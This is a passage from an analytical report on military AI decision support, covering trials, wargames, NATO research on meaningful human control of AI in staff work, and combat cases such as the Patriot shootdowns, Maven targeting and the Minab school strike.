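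The trial also compared machines with people, but a commander needs to know how a crew with the software compares with a crew without it. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. If officers rewrite a fifth of each plan, the Air Force should score the revised plans, because the changes could fix the remaining faults or introduce new ones into plans that were already sound.

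Producing these plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. If each step were as reliable as the best tool, and any failure ruined the plan, about a third of plans would fail unless somebody corrected them. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of its decision functions for the first time, in an event called MASH. One company's software identified possible actions, a second company's matched weapons to them, and a third company's added the supporting forces. Using separate tools makes it easier to replace a weak one, but a mistake by the first can pass through the other two before an officer sees it.

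*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, by Henley, quotes an Air Force captain as saying that a crew that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task could now do five or six in that time. The captain was comparing one week with the next, and in between the crew had gained practice and the developers had improved the software. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends again showed much faster decisions.

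Another sprint followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said the event demonstrated that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which quotes her, gives no workload scores or accuracy figures. Ohlund said that the sprints were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That would make them more like staff work, but it would also make it much harder to judge whether an answer is viable.

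The published results from these events include no measurements of cognitive bias. The nearest thing to evidence of one is a remark by Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the second sprint. Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needed investigating, a particular Air Force reconnaissance aircraft came automatically to mind, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. This sounds like availability bias, and software that lists every service's equipment could plausibly correct it. But Mucheberger also admitted lacking the training to use the other services' systems, so the cause may have been ignorance rather than bias.

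### Wargames at NATO and the staff college

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first wargame experiment with AI on 28 November 2025, using the game Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played the whole game alone and told a coherent story but made serious procedural errors. In the second, it helped human players, and it was better at teaching them the rules than at carrying them out. In the third, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format and repeated the test, and the AI followed them much better.

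A staff that judges a wargame by whether the story makes sense could miss errors like those in the first result. At the bridge, for example, a model might describe a convincing night crossing in which one battalion moves twice in the same turn. The improvement in the third phase is encouraging because reformatting a rulebook takes little work, but the account gives no error counts. The experiment tested how well AI performed various jobs in a wargame, and did not compare players' judgment with and without it. Wolfe states that the game in which NATO attachés faced an AI-run Russia did not evaluate the attachés' decisions either. Magnuson (2026) reports that NATO has since used AI, on a small scale, to help organise one of its major exercises.

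The US Army's staff college did include a comparison in a wargame on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 officers fought for access to the sea in a fictional Pacific campaign, and a language model ruled on the outcome of each turn. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by instructors and students at the college for Small Wars Journal, reports that the groups completed nine turns in less than three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. The article calls this a fivefold increase, but nine is the total for both groups. Each group averaged four and a half turns, about two to five times as many as a team working by hand.

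The article also argues that the nine turns were equivalent to 900, because the model ran hundreds of random variations within each one. Repeating a battle this way shows how much luck could change the result, but it does not test a different plan or an assumption that is the same in every run.

The article also reports that the groups with AI identified 40 per cent more risks and possible branches in the plan. It does not explain how anyone counted these, or how the college decided which groups would use AI. The groups with AI also played more turns, which gave them more chances to find risks. If a team working by hand found ten risks in a turn and a half, and a group with AI found 14 in four and a half, the group with AI would have found more in total but fewer than half as many per turn. The higher total could still benefit a staff, but it would come from having time for more turns, and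 would not show that the officers had become more willing to look for flaws in their own plan.

In the sixth turn, the model spotted a fuel shortage at a staging base before the supply officers had noticed it. This was valuable, and a record-keeper that doesn't tire should prevent such oversights, but the episode is not evidence about bias. The one systematic error the article describes was a bias in the model, which the officers offset using their own tables. The model underestimated the density of enemy missile salvos, and its loss estimates were sometimes too optimistic.

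After each turn the model produced 800 to 1,200 words, and the officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to check them. Most adults read about 250 words a minute, so one person would need at least three minutes to read even the shortest output. The officers could have divided up the text or started reading before the meeting. But a check this quick is better at catching a surprising figure than a missing consideration, and omissions were the most common fault when researchers tested models on full sets of orders.

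### Trials of staff work

The staff college also tested AI on mission analysis. In Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), Weist and Kepley report that 14 students took about five hours to do the analysis by hand, while two students with a set of AI agents took two hours, including an hour to set the agents up. That is roughly 70 person-hours against four. A staff waiting for an estimate from its intelligence section would find this very useful.

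Weist and Kepley scored the AI's briefing by how closely it matched the one produced by 14 students. It scored 60 per cent overall, and 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. This score cannot show that the AI did better than people. If the students had overlooked a fuel limit and the agents had found it, the AI would have lost points for the difference. The score also cannot reveal bias, because a briefing that copied all the students' biases would get full marks. Weist and Kepley say that the AI's impartiality exposed hidden assumptions, but they did not measure this.

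Comparing the AI's output with several human plans would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much competent staffs differ. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* takes this approach to defending computer networks, comparing AI-generated plans with several that human experts wrote for NATO's 2025 Locked Shields exercise.

The US Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found from surveys and the supplier's usage records that students used the model mostly in the early stages of planning, especially mission analysis. They also used it more when working outside their own field. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when planning supplies than when planning artillery.

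This is a sensible way to fill a gap in knowledge, but officers then rely most on the model where they are least able to spot its mistakes. In the two-choice model of team accuracy, they would probably accept more useful corrections and also give up more right answers. The Marine trial did not record whether the advice was right, so it can't show which effect was larger. Chapa and Cantu also found that students in small groups often asked one another instead of the model. If a group already agrees, it may never ask the model for an objection.

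One US brigade staff used AI to question its plan rather than to write it. The Modern War Institute reports that the brigade's executive officer asked a model for awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and took them to a planning meeting. AI "took a back seat" while the staff developed courses of action. Used this way, AI resembles a devil's advocate, which could counter groupthink, and officers still have to find the answers. A staff could test the practice by counting how many questions led to a change in the plan and asking independent judges whether the changes were improvements.

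The volume of output is a poor substitute for such a test. In another exercise described in Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages grew to an average of 20 with a language model's help. At 400 words a page, a commander would need about half an hour to read one, compared with five minutes before. The extra pages may contain a warning that could save the plan, but the commander is also more likely to miss it in a longer document.

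Observers reported biases in only one event, the Army War College's game in July 2025, where a flawed AI plan anchored a team. Wilcox and Metcalf add that the organisers, having learned from earlier experiments, had discouraged the team from using AI at the start, but that the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. A waiting period may therefore do little good unless the staff must write down its own plan before the period ends. The game included no comparison that could show how often this kind of anchoring happens, or whether the team would have become just as attached to a flawed plan by one of its own members.

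### A trial that would measure bias

Many of these trials needed judges to decide whether a plan was good. A test for bias can avoid the need for judges by comparing people's answers to two versions of a problem, as tests for bias in language models do. Such a test would work even for Ohlund's ambiguous problems.

Suppose a staff college wants to know whether an AI assistant reduces order effects in its intelligence sections. It writes eight short problems about whether an enemy will defend a bridge. Each contains the same number of independent reports for and against, and a report's arrival time carries no information. Every section sees four problems with the reports of trenches and other signs of a defence first, and four with those reports last. The college varies which problems get which report order from section to section, so that a difficult problem does not distort the result. It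 draws lots to decide which sections get the assistant, and every section states the probability of a defence after reading all the reports.

The measure of bias is the average estimate when signs of a defence come last, minus the average when they come first. The equivalent gap was nine points among the untrained students on the simulated ship. If the gap is nine points in sections without the assistant and three in sections with it, the assistant has removed two thirds of the order effect.

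Giving each section several problems keeps the trial to a practical size. If each section judged only one problem, and estimates typically varied by 15 points between sections, the college would need nearly 800 sections for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that six-point improvement. If each section judged eight problems, and its answers to similar problems typically varied by ten points, about 44 sections would be enough, provided the order effect itself did not vary much between sections. A single wargame with two groups would be too small to detect an improvement of this size.

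An assistant could also close the gap in a useless way, by persuading everyone to answer 50 per cent every time. The college should therefore include some problems with known odds, like the aircraft in the ship experiment, and check whether the estimates move closer to the right answer. In a few other problems, the assistant should give wrong advice, and sections should record an estimate before they see it, so that the college can also measure automation bias. All sections should have the same total time, including time spent reading the assistant's output.

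A third set of sections should work without AI and average three officers' private estimates. If the officers read the same reports in different orders, each ending with a different one, their order effects would partly cancel.

The Air Force could run a similar test with little change to its sprints, which already compare crews with and without software. It would need one set of problems in which an Air Force aircraft is the best choice and another, equally difficult, in which a ship or satellite is. For example, crews without software might find the best option 80 per cent of the time in the first set and 50 per cent in the second. If software raises these figures to 90 and 60, crews are choosing better but still favour their own service by 30 points. If it raises them to 90 and 85, most of the preference has gone. Some crews should also be given a printed list of what each service's equipment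 can do instead of the software. If the list narrows the gap as much as the software does, the crews' problem was a lack of information.

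## NATO and allied research on dividing control between staff and AI

The trials described so far mostly measured how fast and how well people plan with an AI assistant. Few examined how best to divide the jobs of deciding what the assistant may do, checking its output and stopping it if necessary. Researchers in NATO countries have studied this division for years. Much of their work grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, but it also applies to software that only advises.

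### How NATO's research groups work

NATO's Science and Technology Organization has some research staff, but much of its work depends on scientists paid by member and partner countries. Seven panels, each covering a field such as sensors or human factors, manage this work with a modelling and simulation group. A panel sets up a team to study one subject for a fixed period, and it can also hold workshops, symposia and lecture series. Each activity's name combines the panel's initials with a number, so HFM-330 is an activity of the Human Factors and Medicine panel. The teams produce research rather than policy, and no army has to adopt their recommendations.

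The panel's interest moved from teamwork towards control. HFM-247 worked on human-autonomy teaming, and HFM-322 was a workshop on meaningful human control. HFM-330 then spent four years on methods for keeping that control. Its members came from government laboratories, universities and companies in the United States, Australia and several European countries. Its final report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), is dated December, but GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* gives the release date as 14 January 2026.

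The HFM-377 symposium, which drew 180 participants from 28 countries, considered human control of AI in information warfare, including operations meant to influence what people believe. Its summary, NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, treats control as a practical need in interpreting data and coordinating operations. That description fits staff work better than the usual example of a person deciding whether to fire a weapon.

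### What counts as control

HFM-330's working description appears in a symposium paper by two scientists at Dstl, the British defence laboratory. According to Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, people have control if they can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI system, whether to bring about an effect they want or to prevent one they don't. An earlier NATO team had split control into six dimensions, which apply to a staff planning the bridge crossing as follows:

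- freedom of choice: the operations officer can pick any workable plan, not just accept or reject the one on the screen
- influence over the system: the officer can change what the software does, either live or by setting limits beforehand
- time: there is long enough to take in the advice, decide and act
- understanding of the situation: the officer knows where the units are and what the enemy is doing
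- understanding of the system: the officer knows how good the data are and why the software made its recommendation
- prediction: the officer can foresee what the software will do if, say, the bridge is blown

The NATO team stressed that each of these is a matter of degree. A high score on one also can't make up for a low score on another. An officer who scored ten out of ten on five of them and zero for time would average 8.3 but have no control. In the US staff college wargame, the officers who hurriedly checked the model's rulings had full authority to reject them, but probably too little time to find a reason to.

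Diplomats at the UN use the term "nominal human control" for this kind of arrangement, in which a person is in the system mainly to satisfy a rule. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), by a Dutch group at the research institute TNO, sets a stricter test. People must make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety, privacy or freedom, and machines may only carry out moral decisions that people have already made. The test also bars any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would rule out most AI in a headquarters, because software that picks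 ten reports out of 300 influences almost everything the commander decides afterwards. HFM-330's description suits staff work better because it requires only that people can steer the system in time.

### Control tasks before, during and after an operation

Discussions of control often concentrate on the moment when a person approves or stops something. Boardman and McNeish argue that this is too narrow, and they use a framework by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues that sorts controls by period (before, during and after deployment) and by layer (governance, people and organisations, and engineering). Much of the control turns out to lie with people who never enter the headquarters, such as the official who writes the requirements or the engineer who chooses the training data. A brigade could divide the remaining tasks like this:

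| Control task | When | Who does it | How software can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set goals, limits and permissions | Before | Commander, with legal and operations advisers | Warn when a draft plan breaks a limit |
| Allocate work | Before, revised during | Chief of staff | Show tasks that nobody has |
| Test the system and train its users | Before | Engineers, evaluators and the staff | Simulate missions |
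| Monitor | During | Duty officer | Flag missing data and unusual results |
| Approve | During | Officer with authority for that action | Link each recommendation to its evidence |
| Override or change a limit | During | The same officer, or the commander | List what the old instruction has already affected |
| Stop | During | Anyone the commander has named | Halt and hand over the current state of the work |
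| Review | After | Staff, engineers and sometimes investigators | Supply a log of advice and decisions |

Van Diggelen and colleagues call the tasks done in advance "prior control" and those done live "realtime control." Prior control gives people time to think, but they have to guess the circumstances. With realtime control, people can know the circumstances if the information reaches them, but they may have only seconds to consider it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping realtime control for late adjustments.

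In one of their examples, Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can call in artillery or an air strike, approach the building and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. A commander could have ruled beforehand that nobody may bomb an inhabited building, but the soldiers still wouldn't know whether the rule applied to this one. The commander could also have decided in advance what to do in case of doubt, which would leave the soldiers with less to decide.

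The wording of a limit also affects how much the machine decides. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo, which only carries out a decision made at launch, with an unmanned vessel told to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a particular ship's acoustic signature falls between the two. They concede that the boundary between carrying out a decision and making one is unclear. The instructions a staff gives its planning software vary in the same way. "Propose no target within 500 metres of the hospital" requires little interpretation, while "avoid excessive harm to civilians" leaves most of the judgment to the software.

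Prior control could affect the staff's biases as well as the software's behaviour. Suppose an intelligence section that expects an attack in the north writes down in advance that it will reconsider if patrols find bridging equipment in the south. If a patrol then finds some, the section can still explain the report away, as the Army analysts did in the 1989 experiment, but only by overruling its own written test. Prior control can also make a bias worse. If the section tells the software to send alerts only about activity in the north, the software will apply that mistake to every report.

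The Australian researcher Kate Devitt, a member of HFM-330, has developed prior control furthest. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes advance control directives, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would consider likely contingencies beforehand and authorise particular responses to each. The analogy is weak because an enemy who learns the limits can use them for protection, which a disease cannot do. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention opponents who already do this by placing weapons in hospitals and places of worship.

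Review changes the next operation, although it looks like the least urgent task. Boardman and McNeish want units to report failures, misuse and any loss of control, and to retest a system quickly whenever engineers retrain it. Elands (2023), also from TNO, proposes a method called the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop for keeping an AI system's objectives in line with the values of the people concerned as the situation changes. The easiest form of review for a staff is probably a log of the officer's own first answer, the advice and the final decision. Researchers use the same sequence to count helpful and harmful advice.

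### How the controls affect one another

The HFM-330 report identifies 17 methods of keeping control, from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for whole organisations, according to a summary by Nordic Defence Sector. The group found no universal solution, but it relates the methods to one another in what it calls a holistic bow-tie model. Six members of the group and four other researchers had already published a version of the model in a book chapter, *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), which builds it up in steps.

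Flemisch and colleagues begin with a feedback loop in which someone observes a situation, compares it with what they want and acts to bring the two closer. That person has control only if their influence is strong enough to keep the situation in a state they prefer. The researchers then add other people, followed by a machine with its own loop, which may run faster than the human one and have different biases. They note that people may be tempted to follow the machine because it is quicker. To cooperate, each side has to watch what the other is doing, detect conflicts between their actions, resolve them and agree who does what next. This takes effort, and Flemisch and colleagues warn that too much negotiation can cancel the benefit of working together.

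The bow tie diagram comes from accident analysis in the chemical industry. Engineers draw a dangerous event as the knot, put what leads up to it on the left, and put its consequences and ways to limit them on the right. Suppose an AI system has marked a column of refugees as enemy supply trucks, and the artillery will fire in ten minutes. On the left are the training images, the limits on targets, the testing and the duty officer's course. On the right are an order to cease fire, medical help and an inquiry whose findings are used to change the training images. Flemisch and colleagues nest the diagram in layers, from one officer and one program through linked systems and organisations to whole societies, because a law or a budget cut can cause the error just as a bad training image can.

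The diagram is useful because controls that look good separately can work badly together. Testing tends to remove the easy errors, such as school buses photographed in full daylight, and leave the difficult ones for the duty officer. Suppose the system would make 100 such errors in a year and testing eliminates 80 of them. If the officer caught half of the remaining 20, the rate for all errors in training, ten would get through, but 16 get through if the officer catches only a fifth of them because they are harder.

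Flemisch and colleagues don't provide a way to do this calculation with real figures, and they acknowledge that nobody can yet quantify the points at which an organisation goes from success to failure. If a headquarters had the resources for only three of the 17 methods, the bow tie would show where each one fits but not which three to choose.

The model also limits how far in advance people can exercise control. Rules of engagement are indirect control because people write them long before anyone applies them. Flemisch and colleagues argue that the longer this interval and the more complex the system, the harder the result is to predict, until most people would no longer call it control. One remedy they discuss is confining a system to a certain area. The equivalent for planning software might be permissions that expire after a day unless somebody renews them.

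### Team design patterns in a multi-domain plan

A team design pattern is a reusable description of who does what in a recurring situation. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) suggests that headquarters could use such patterns to modernise how staff cells work, combining patterns to suit the task. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose them as a way to build human control into a team from the start while letting the division of labour change with circumstances.

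The right pattern for dividing control depends partly on the kind of AI. The HFM-330 report distinguishes older planning and search programs, deep learning, generative AI, and groups of AI systems that work together. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that preprogrammed systems are easier to control because they usually behave predictably. The other kinds pose different problems for a staff.

A division wants to cross a river at dawn. Helicopters will land troops on the far bank, a cyber team will blind the enemy's air defence radar, a satellite will photograph the landing area and artillery will support the crossing. The radar should be blind from 05:10 to 05:40, and the helicopters will be within its range for 25 minutes.

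On the evening before, the commander states the goal and two limits: no helicopter may fly within range of a working radar, and the cyber team may not touch the power grid, which also supplies a hospital. A scheduling program then produces timetables that stay within both limits, and the staff choose one. The program's behaviour is easy to predict. The danger to control is a badly written limit, because the program will apply it as written.

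The staff make separate estimates of the number of missile launchers near the landing area. An intelligence officer writes down a figure from the satellite pictures before seeing the count from an image-recognition model. If the two differ by more than two launchers, a second officer looks at the pictures. It is hard to tell why a deep-learning model counted a lorry as a launcher, so the staff check its count against an independent one instead of an explanation.

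When a language model drafts the order, the main risk is omission, as it was in the MA-Bench tests of mission analysis. Each specialist therefore starts from a list of what the order must contain and checks the draft for every item.

During the operation, the scheduling program may shift refuelling and supply times by up to ten minutes without asking, but it must refer any other change to the duty officer. At 04:30 the cyber team reports that it can't shut down the radar until 05:20. The radar will then be off for only 20 minutes, but the helicopters need 25 minutes to fly through its range. The program finds two options. The cyber team could keep the radar off for longer by attacking the power grid, which the commander has forbidden. Or the helicopters could land farther from the bridge, which would cut their time within range to 18 minutes but add an hour's march. The second option is within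 the limits, but the program isn't allowed to make that change itself, so the duty officer takes it to the commander, who must decide before take-off at 04:50.

The pattern also has to specify what happens if the commander doesn't answer. In this one, the helicopters stay on the ground. Letting them take off unless someone objects would be faster, but they would then also take off if a broken radio kept an objection from getting through.

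Patterns like these make each handover explicit, and a staff can rehearse them. But they work only for changes somebody foresaw. If refugees gather overnight at a refuelling site and no limit covers them, the program will keep sending helicopters there. Combining systems creates another gap, which Boardman and McNeish list among the main unsolved problems. Suppose the scheduler delays an ammunition delivery by ten minutes, and a separate artillery program brings its fire forward by ten. Both have stayed within their limits, but the guns could be empty for up to 20 minutes. Somebody has to watch the whole plan, and patterns written for individual programs don't assign anyone to do that.

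### Whether a person can supervise a fast system

Under supervisory control, a person watches an automated system and steps in when it goes wrong. Tsamados and Taddeo (2024) identify this as the main approach to controlling AI in use, but consider it inadequate for complex interactions with newer systems. Boardman and McNeish list four situations in which it may not work at all: the enemy jams communications, the system has to react too quickly, there are too many systems to watch, or the information is too complex to take in.

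Even when none of these applies, attention is a problem. In a 1940s experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. An officer watching software that is nearly always right has much the same job. Devitt cites more recent research showing that when operators are bored and disengaged, their minds wander, they stop making an effort, they persist with a plan that no longer fits, and they fail to see things in front of them.

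A supervisor has to understand the situation as well as pay attention to it. In 1995 the human factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an automated adviser. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the machine understood the situation less well and were slower to decide after it failed. Both effects were smaller in people who had shared the decisions with it. This is a reason to give the supervising officer part of the planning, even when the software could do it all.

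Road traffic provides the most public evidence. Some cars steer themselves but require the driver to watch throughout, and Flemisch and colleagues place these in an "unsafe valley" between cars that only assist the driver and cars that can handle the road for a time. In 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian despite having a safety driver on board, and investigators examined complacency as a central issue. The comparison with a headquarters has limits. A staff usually has minutes to react, rather than a driver's second or two, but it cannot see the hazard directly.

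Extra time to check recommendations doesn't help if they arrive too quickly. Suppose an officer takes two minutes on average to check a recommendation, and so can check at most 30 an hour. If arrivals and checking times vary at random, queueing theory gives the average time between a recommendation's arrival and the officer's decision as 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number the officer can check per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour. With 15 arrivals an hour, the average is four minutes. It rises to 12 minutes with 25 arrivals and to an hour with 29, even though the officer can still check recommendations slightly faster than they arrive. If advice is worthless after ten minutes, 8 per cent of it would be worthless by the time the officer decided at 15 arrivals an hour, and 43 per cent at 25.

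Letting the software handle routine cases and send the officer the exceptions saves time only if the officer can understand each exception quickly. Exceptions take longer than routine cases, particularly for someone who has not been following the routine ones. If six an hour reach the officer and each takes ten minutes, the officer again has no time to spare and the queue grows without limit. If each takes six minutes, the average wait is 15 minutes, which is longer than before the change. The software should therefore include the relevant background with each exception.

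Devitt suggests that running simulations at a different tempo before the operation could help people learn where their attention is needed. A staff could rehearse the night's plan slowly, stop at each point where the software might refer a decision to them, and agree what they would do. They would then have done part of the thinking before decisions start to queue. This doesn't make them faster at handling events they did not rehearse.

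Chiou and Lee's *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, written for the HFM-377 symposium, adds that capable, interactive AI has undermined the assumption behind much of the older research that a machine performs a well-defined task while a person supervises it. A language model used to draft, argue and answer questions has no single output to watch. Every prompt may influence the model's replies, and every reply may influence the officer, so counting approvals and overrides would miss most of their interaction.

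### Measuring control

HFM-330's members tried to turn control into requirements that engineers can test. Boardman and McNeish reproduce the drafts, which cover each of the six dimensions. For example, an AI system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. Where square brackets appear, each project has to supply its own figure and a test, normally with users in a live or simulated setting.

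Leaving the figures blank is reasonable, because a missile defence crew and a logistics cell need very different amounts of time. But choosing the figures is most of the work, and a project team under pressure could choose ones that its system already meets. Boardman and McNeish say the field still needs to develop specific methods, and the HFM-377 summary also calls for robust measures of control.

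An army could fill in the brackets as follows. In a simulated operation, the software occasionally makes a wrong recommendation, and a trained duty officer has to notice and stop it before the order goes out. The army might require officers to succeed in at least 90 per cent of cases. If 20 officers face one case each and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To rule out a failure rate above 10 per cent, the army would need 29 successes and no failures.

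Such a test would also need plenty of correct recommendations, or an officer could pass by overriding every one. The results would then show how often staff override incorrect recommendations and how often they override correct ones, which are the two rates in the two-choice model. A count of overrides can't replace these rates, because an officer who never overrides the software may not be paying attention, or the software may have made no mistakes that day.

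Evaluators can also measure the other dimensions. To test prediction, they can describe ten situations, ask officers what the software will do in each, and then run it. To test understanding of the situation, they can pause a simulation, blank the screens, and ask where the units are and what is likely to happen next. Good outcomes alone would be weak evidence of control, because a staff that has lost control of its software may still win the battle. Flemisch and colleagues make the related point that people can often judge decisions under uncertainty as right or wrong only in hindsight.

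The work with military users is at an earlier stage. Van Diggelen and colleagues applied some of their methods with military users in a case study of soldiers and robots doing search and rescue, to envisage how such a team might operate. A robot looking for casualties raises different problems from a program that writes plans. Two NATO-accredited centres have produced work closer to the headquarters. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026) draws on a workshop about command at the operational level, where a headquarters directs a whole campaign, and stresses culture, trust, training and knowledge of the system. People who work in such headquarters are well placed to identify the obstacles, but their opinions can't show whether one division of control leads to better decisions than another.

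A staff college could compare two ways of dividing control between staff and AI. Half of its planning teams would approve every change the software proposed during an exercise. The other half would spend an hour beforehand writing limits, permissions and the evidence that would make them change the plan, and would then see only the exceptions. Both groups would have the same total time and face the same wrong recommendations and the same unforeseen event. The first group should handle the unforeseen event better if live attention matters, and the wrong recommendations worse if the officers are overloaded. The organisers could also send each team a report that contradicts its favoured theory, and record whether the teams that had written down in advance what evidence would change their plan were quicker to change their minds.

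## What combat use of AI decision support shows

Armed forces relied on machine advice in combat long before anyone tested a language model on staff work. These cases involved real enemies and consequences, which no laboratory can reproduce. But the evidence comes from official inquiries, anonymous interviews and testimony by officials who run the programmes, so its value depends heavily on who supplied it.

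### The Patriot cases of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed the three people aboard. The system had classified one as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In another incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

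The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, spent ten months examining Patriot's performance. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado described similar training and estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide.

That approach suits a heavy missile attack, when stopping to consider each target could be fatal. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the system was 99.99 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft would have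 no reason to expect such a high share of false alarms.

The operators were following this training, so automation bias is at best a partial explanation. More sceptical operators would also have had little other information to use, because the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and weak communications could leave a battery "very much alone". The Board recommended giving operators more control and repairing the identification and communications systems. A rule to trust the computer more might have helped aboard the USS Vincennes, where the ship's system held the right data, but it would have made the Patriot problem worse.

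These shootings are the best-documented cases of combat automation discussed here, because the Board heard from Army and Air Force investigators and from the manufacturer. But its full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. CNAS, a US think tank, presents the shootings as a lesson for newer autonomous systems. The Board also judged that the batteries had certainly stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, which shows why armies want such systems.

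### Maven, from detection to strike

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting, built largely by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme to help analysts who were spending 16-hour days watching drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works.

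The software combines data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 in 2024. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. A user can then select a target and compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software ranks these options. The user can order the strike and watch the result in the same system, whereas staff previously had to copy information between eight or nine.

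Adding language models lets users query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude provided these functions in Maven at the start of the Iran war, but the Pentagon has since ordered its contractors to stop using it after a dispute over contract terms.

Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose each target took 100 minutes and software cut collection from 97 minutes to two. A headquarters could process the same number of targets and spend 98 minutes analysing each one, or keep analysis at three minutes and process 20 targets in the time one used to take. CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour, but that depends on how a commander uses the time saved.

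The often-repeated figure that 20 people with Maven can match 2,000 without it comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The 18th Airborne Corps, a large Army headquarters, used a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The paper compares this cell with the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which could draw on more than 2,000 staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) later shortened this comparison to 20 people accomplishing what had required a team of 2,000.

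The comparison is a weak basis for deciding how many people a headquarters needs. It compares an exercise with a war, and sensors and communications improved for two decades between them. It's also unclear whether the two totals count people doing the same jobs. Maven probably saves a great deal of labour, but nobody has shown that it saves 99 per cent in combat.

### What officials reported from the Iran war

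Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the system identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons.

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. Stanley heads the Pentagon office that runs Maven and was asking for more investment. The statement claims that the software cut targeting from "days into seconds", then says that it cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. These may be different steps, but the statement doesn't define either. It also says that the question is no longer whether the technology works, but it gives no figures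 for mistaken targets.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command, told senators that AI tools had sped up warnings to aircrew. Moving top-secret intelligence into a cockpit used to take 20 to 30 minutes, he said, but with them a team of nine could convert it to a lower classification and deliver it in two to three seconds. He also said the command had data indicating that this had saved many aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

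It is plausible that the tool saved aircraft, since a warning about a missile launcher is far more useful before the aircraft reaches it. But the command has not published the data, and estimating how many aircraft were saved requires guessing what each pilot would have done without the warning. The tool also helped by removing a delay rather than by correcting a bias in the staff's judgment.

### The school at Minab

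On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By most accounts, the strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible for the strike on the school (*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, The Straits Times, September). It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, Gulf News). The White House and State Department rejected the mission's report, but American officials had told reporters in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to US forces, and probably to an error on the target list (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

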